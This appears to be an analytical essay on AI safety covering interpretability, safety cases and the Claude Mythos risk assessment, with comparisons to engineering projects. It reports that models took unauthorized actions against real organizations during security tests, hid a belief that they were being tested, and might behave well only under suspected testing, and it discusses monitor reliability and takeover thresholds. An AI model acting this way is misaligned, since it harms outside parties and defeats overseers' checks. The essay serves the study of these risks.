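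Even a model's abilities don't always follow the trend. OpenAI reported a reasoning test on which larger models had done worse and worse, until GPT-4 did well. The equations for reinforcement learning in the previous section come closer to predicting how a model will behave, but only for misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of and measured.

### Inside the network

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network. In 2026, its results improved sharply for individual neurons, the small units that respond to particular patterns in text. In 2023, a project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. The leading explanation was that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated ideas. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the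 fronts of cars.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread this evidence, because many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed from a single idea. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an early audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron responses have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are still unexplained.

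Cammarata offers these percentages only as a rough guide. They depend on what counts as one job and on how weak a response must be for researchers to ignore it. The model has about 1.6 million of these neurons, so even 2% leaves tens of thousands of responses unexplained.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are also sparse, meaning that few of them matter at any moment. They could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activity in one kind of model and raise its error by 2.9%, according to the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). That increase is larger than it seems, because by the scaling law above, halving both the size of the 70-billion-parameter model and its training data would raise its error by about the same amount. The post also points out that nobody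 outside the leading companies knows whether the method works on their unpublished designs.

Describing each part of a network is much less than explaining the whole. ARC's researchers wanted to know how the parts of a 432-parameter network together produced its answers, and they couldn't fully work it out. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic's researchers attempted something similar for single answers from larger models. They trained a more readable "replacement model" to imitate parts of the original, then traced the steps leading to an answer in this model. The replacement chose the same next token as an 18-layer original about half the time. In a second paper, the team wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

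Rare behaviour may be the hardest to explain. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes strong connections between parts of a network that are never active together on ordinary text. Many of these connections are probably interference and serve no useful function, and the paper studies how to recognize them in a single-layer model. But a connection that mattered only in an extremely rare situation, such as a real chance for an AI to take over, might look the same.

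Researchers can also find explanations that aren't there. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard statistics of the time found brain activity that matched the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even of untrained networks, whose numbers are random. They urge researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives. Tigges and colleagues did compare against random directions in the network, which is a good sign.

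Partial explanations are already useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered. They also examined models trained to forget dangerous knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who only asked such a model questions could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

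*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which translates a model's internal activity into sentences. One copy of a model learns to describe a set of internal numbers in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the words must have carried much of the information. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to find cases in which the model's internal activity indicated a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, they confirmed their findings by other means.

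### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was now concentrating on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going well. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

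One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic therefore runs monitors that examine what happens inside its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

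The change makes a complete explanation less likely to arrive soon. One may still be possible, and Cammarata's recent results are a reason to be more hopeful about it. But if Christiano is right that people could lose control of AI in the very near term, developers will probably have to manage without one.

### When lessons carry over

Carlsmith and Christiano hope to learn enough from systems too weak to take over, and don't expect anyone to understand the whole network first. This will work only if the lessons still apply to stronger systems.

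Developers can use a trend in earlier models to predict how the next one will behave only if the same causes operate in both. Suppose they find that three successive models lie in 8%, 4% and 2% of cases. They could expect about 1% from the next model if its lies have the same causes. But a cause that first operates in the next model would not have affected the earlier figures, so developers can't rule it out from the trend.

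Soares uses Newton's physics to show that a theory can be accurate where it has been tested and badly wrong elsewhere. At the speed of a satellite, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by less than one part in a billion. At 90% of the speed of light, it gives less than a third of the true value. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Soares therefore recommends giving a powerful new AI the least ambitious task worth doing, so that people apply their theories in conditions as close as possible to those they have tested.

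The weaker system's good behaviour also has to be genuine, unlike the patient thief's. Soares adds that testers with a good theory of minds could work out how to make a fake chance to take over seem real to an AI. But they would be relying on the theory to be right about this, and they could confirm it only by giving the AI real power.

Finally, developers have to notice problems and fix their causes before the next system arrives. With current models, Anthropic took about seven months to notice one serious incident. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about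 141,000 test records but missed some, and in August found a fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. The search was thorough, but a weakness common to Claude models could affect both the behaviour and the review.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as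 often, even though it often called such an attack harmful when questioned separately. A model's statements about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence of what it will do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the incidents came to light. Christiano and Carlsmith could fairly say that this is how learning from survivable failures is supposed to work, and newer Claude models have behaved better in tests. But Anthropic, which knows these models best, hadn't expected the failures, and on a first critical try its forecast would have to be correct in advance.

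### What a safety case can establish

A developer who wants to argue that a system is safe can set out the argument as a safety case. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three co-authors divided the possible arguments for AI into four kinds:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the system might be able to, but safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could get past the safeguards, but it would not try to.
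- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and his co-authors expected developers to move down this list as AI becomes more capable. Trustworthiness is much harder to show than inability. People can already test for inability by giving a model a hard task and seeing whether it fails, though they have to make sure that the test brings out the model's full ability.

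Carlsmith defined a first critical try as the point from which an AI would succeed in taking over if it tried. By that definition, confidence can no longer rest on the AI being unable to take over or on controls that would stop it. It can rest only on the AI's trustworthiness, perhaps supported by the advice of other AIs, which someone would also have to show are trustworthy. A safety case can therefore be sound for today's model and lose most of its support when a stronger model replaces it.

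In 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues examined how much confidence a safety case can provide. They worked through an argument that a model could not help much with cyberattacks, which is one of the easier claims to argue. Even for this claim, they struggled to quantify their confidence, although trying helped them improve the argument. They also proposed a way to decide which possible objections to investigate first.

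Confidence is harder to justify when it rests on a long argument. If a conclusion depends on eight claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, there is about a 34% chance that at least one is false.

### The case for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 is a real example of such an argument. Its main claim is that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour is low. The assessment updates an argument about earlier models that the company made in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The table shows five of the eight parts of the August argument, and whether each could still support confidence at a first critical try as Carlsmith defines it.

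| What Anthropic argues | Its wording | Could it still help at a first critical try? |
|---|---|---|
| Models do not have strong abilities that they can use covertly | "unlikely" to have them | No |
| Models do not have a severe hidden misalignment that affects them everywhere | "very unlikely" | Yes |
| Severe hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts would do little harm | expected harm is "low" | Only if it would not lead to a takeover attempt |
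| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | "likely" | No |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from hidden misalignment that affects a model everywhere | "somewhat likely" | No |

The other three parts are that misalignment Anthropic already knows about will do little harm, that nobody has deliberately built misalignment into the models, and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

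The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, a review of the training process, and tests of the models' behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could add the sharp fall in unauthorized access during sandbox tests.

Anthropic lists four ways the argument could be wrong. Models may act covertly better, or recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger. Some misalignment may appear only in certain situations, and be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

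The weakest claim is probably that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic admits that its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists, so safety depends heavily on its absence. Of the four kinds of evidence for the claim, two support only "somewhat unlikely" and two only "unlikely", so the conclusion of "very unlikely" has to come from combining them.

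A made-up example shows how much this depends on whether the four checks fail independently. Suppose one model in ten has such a misalignment, each check misses it half the time, and an aligned model always passes. If the checks fail independently, a misaligned model passes all four one time in 16, and a model that passes all four has about a 0.7% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned model that passes one check always passes the others, that chance is about 5%.

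There is some reason to expect the checks to fail together. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would pass the behavioural tests, and if earlier models had done the same, their record would look reassuring too. Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested, and it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Examining its internal activity could expose a deception that the other checks miss, but Anthropic's researchers don't yet trust this method as a main defence.

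METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August argument. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They expect better terms for future reviews. A review like this can find gaps in the reasoning, but it can't show whether the evidence is complete.

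Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but calls such ratings "a function of vibes". That is a little unfair to a document that states its claims and how they could fail. Still, the low risk from Mythos 5.2 today is not good grounds for trusting a successor that could take over, because most of the rows in the table would not apply to it.

### Five points of comparison

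Advanced AI here means a system that may be able to take over. The entries for a novel bridge cover bridges that extend an existing type, such as those at Brooklyn, Quebec and Tacoma. Engineers can sometimes load such a bridge gradually before it opens, but they can't test it in every wind. The margin entry for advanced AI is blank in practice because there is no agreed unit for how far a system is from attempting a takeover. Fermi had such a unit for how far his pile was from a runaway reaction.

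| | Apollo 11 | Chicago Pile-1 | A novel bridge | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known laws | Yes, for motion, gravity and heat | Yes, with a small error in the measured constants | Yes for strength, but designers may overlook a new effect | For average prediction error, but not for aims |
| Safe approach to the danger point | Yes, up to the final descent | Yes, one layer at a time | In part, through models and gradual loading | Only while the system is too weak to take over |
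| Measurable margin | For many parts, but not for the whole mission | Yes | Yes, for the loads that designers expect | No agreed measure |
| Correction after the start | Often, through backups, aborts and ground control | Yes, within about two seconds | Often, if the problem develops slowly | Only if the system allows it or can't prevent it |
| Opponent within the system | No | No | No | Possibly |
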